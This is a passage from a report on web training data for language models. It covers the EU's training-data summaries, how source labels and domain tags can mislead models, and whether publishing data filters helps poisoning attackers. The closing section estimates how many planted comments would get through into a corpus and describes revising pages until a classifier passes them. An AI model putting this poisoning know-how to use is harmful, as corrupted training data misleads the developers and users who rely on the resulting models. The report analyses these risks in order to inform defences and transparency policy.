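### How a source label could be exploited

If a model did learn to give more weight to text from some web addresses than others, those addresses would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to mislead it. A comment planted under the newspaper's article would carry the newspaper's label, and so would a false article published by someone who bought the domain after the paper closed. A filter lets such text into the corpus, while a learned label could also make the model more likely to treat it as true.

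A source could also earn trust honestly and then misuse it. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a statement agreed with the rest of its training data. If the effect exists in real training, a model might believe a state broadcaster's lies about a war because the broadcaster is accurate on most other subjects.

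In this kind of learning, text counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the corpus, whether or not it is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could support one another and so appear consistent. A network of sites might gain credibility by repeating the same claims, though deduplication would remove many of the copies. Because no editor chooses which sources to trust, this approach avoids the biases of a hand-made list, but it gives the most influence to whoever publishes most.

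The labels also affect a model's answers after training, when anyone can type them into a prompt. Gao and colleagues put different addresses before questions from a common-sense test. Their model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could improve results. This gives developers an easy way to steer a model, but a false address in a prompt could steer it too.

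A developer could reduce these risks by labelling comments separately, adding dates and keeping labels out of users' control. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) studies models that receive reliability labels while checking claims. It argues that the labels should not decide the verdict, partly because the ratings behind them can be disputed.

### The EU's summary of training data

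None of these techniques reveals to the public which sources a developer used. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Providers of some older models have until 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the summary. Providers must name their crawlers, say when they collected the text and describe what they collected. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary is due by the time the model goes on sale in the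 EU.

For a crawl as broad as Common Crawl's in February 2026, 10% would be about 3.7 million domains. Text is concentrated in relatively few domains, so such a list could cover most of what a developer collected. The owner of the regional newspaper could search it for the paper's name, and a researcher could compare it with lists of state media or with credibility ratings. The list would not show which pages passed the developer's filters or how often each page appeared in training.

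Companies were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 in August and thought another 20 were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which crawl, so readers could not look up the pages.

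By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
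| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. The high marks for Pleias and Apertus still show that a developer can publish a detailed summary. The AI Office is investigating compliance, and companies that break the rule risk fines.

### Publishing filters without helping attackers

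Most of what outsiders know about bias in these filters comes from developers who published their methods or data. Gururangan and colleagues could test GPT-3's filter on school newspapers only because OpenAI had described how it worked. Li and colleagues could count state media in FineWeb because anyone can download it. Critics can't check a secret filter for the same faults, so its developer may never hear about them.

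The same openness helps attackers. Graf and colleagues note that developers who publish their sources and tools make it easier to rehearse an attack, though nobody has measured how much this helps. As a rough upper estimate from their figures, an attacker commenting on pages without knowing which would pass the filters would need about 6,300 successful posts to get 250 into Dolma 3. Knowing which pages would pass would reduce that to about 350, assuming the crawler collected every page again. Publishing the filters could therefore reduce the number of posts needed by a factor of up to 18.

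Secrecy protects closed developers less than this comparison suggests, because an attacker can practise on a public filter. Yu and Xiong's rewriting experiment showed that pages revised to score higher with one quality model can also score higher with another. A closed filter with similar criteria would probably have the same weakness, and fewer people could find it.

Some defences keep working even when attackers know about them. If a developer deletes all user comments, an attacker gains nothing by reading the filtering code. Copying Wikipedia's articles in a random order also holds up, because an attacker who knows the rule still can't predict when a particular article will be copied. Score cutoffs are easier to defeat, because an attacker who can run the classifier can revise a page until it passes. Repeating the highest-scoring pages several times, as Dolma 3 does, increases the reward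 for raising a page's score.

A developer who relies on cutoffs could publish the filter only after training, or let independent auditors examine it in confidence. Delay would help less if the next model used much the same filter, as often happens. Developers were still using OpenAI's Reddit rule years after GPT-2. Confidential audits would keep the details from attackers, but the public would have to trust the auditors, and outside critics could not repeat the tests.

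Publishing lists of domains is easier to justify. A list would show attackers which sites supply the most text, but Common Crawl's public rankings already give them a good idea. Without a list, the newspaper's owner has no reliable way to learn whether a closed developer used the paper's reporting.
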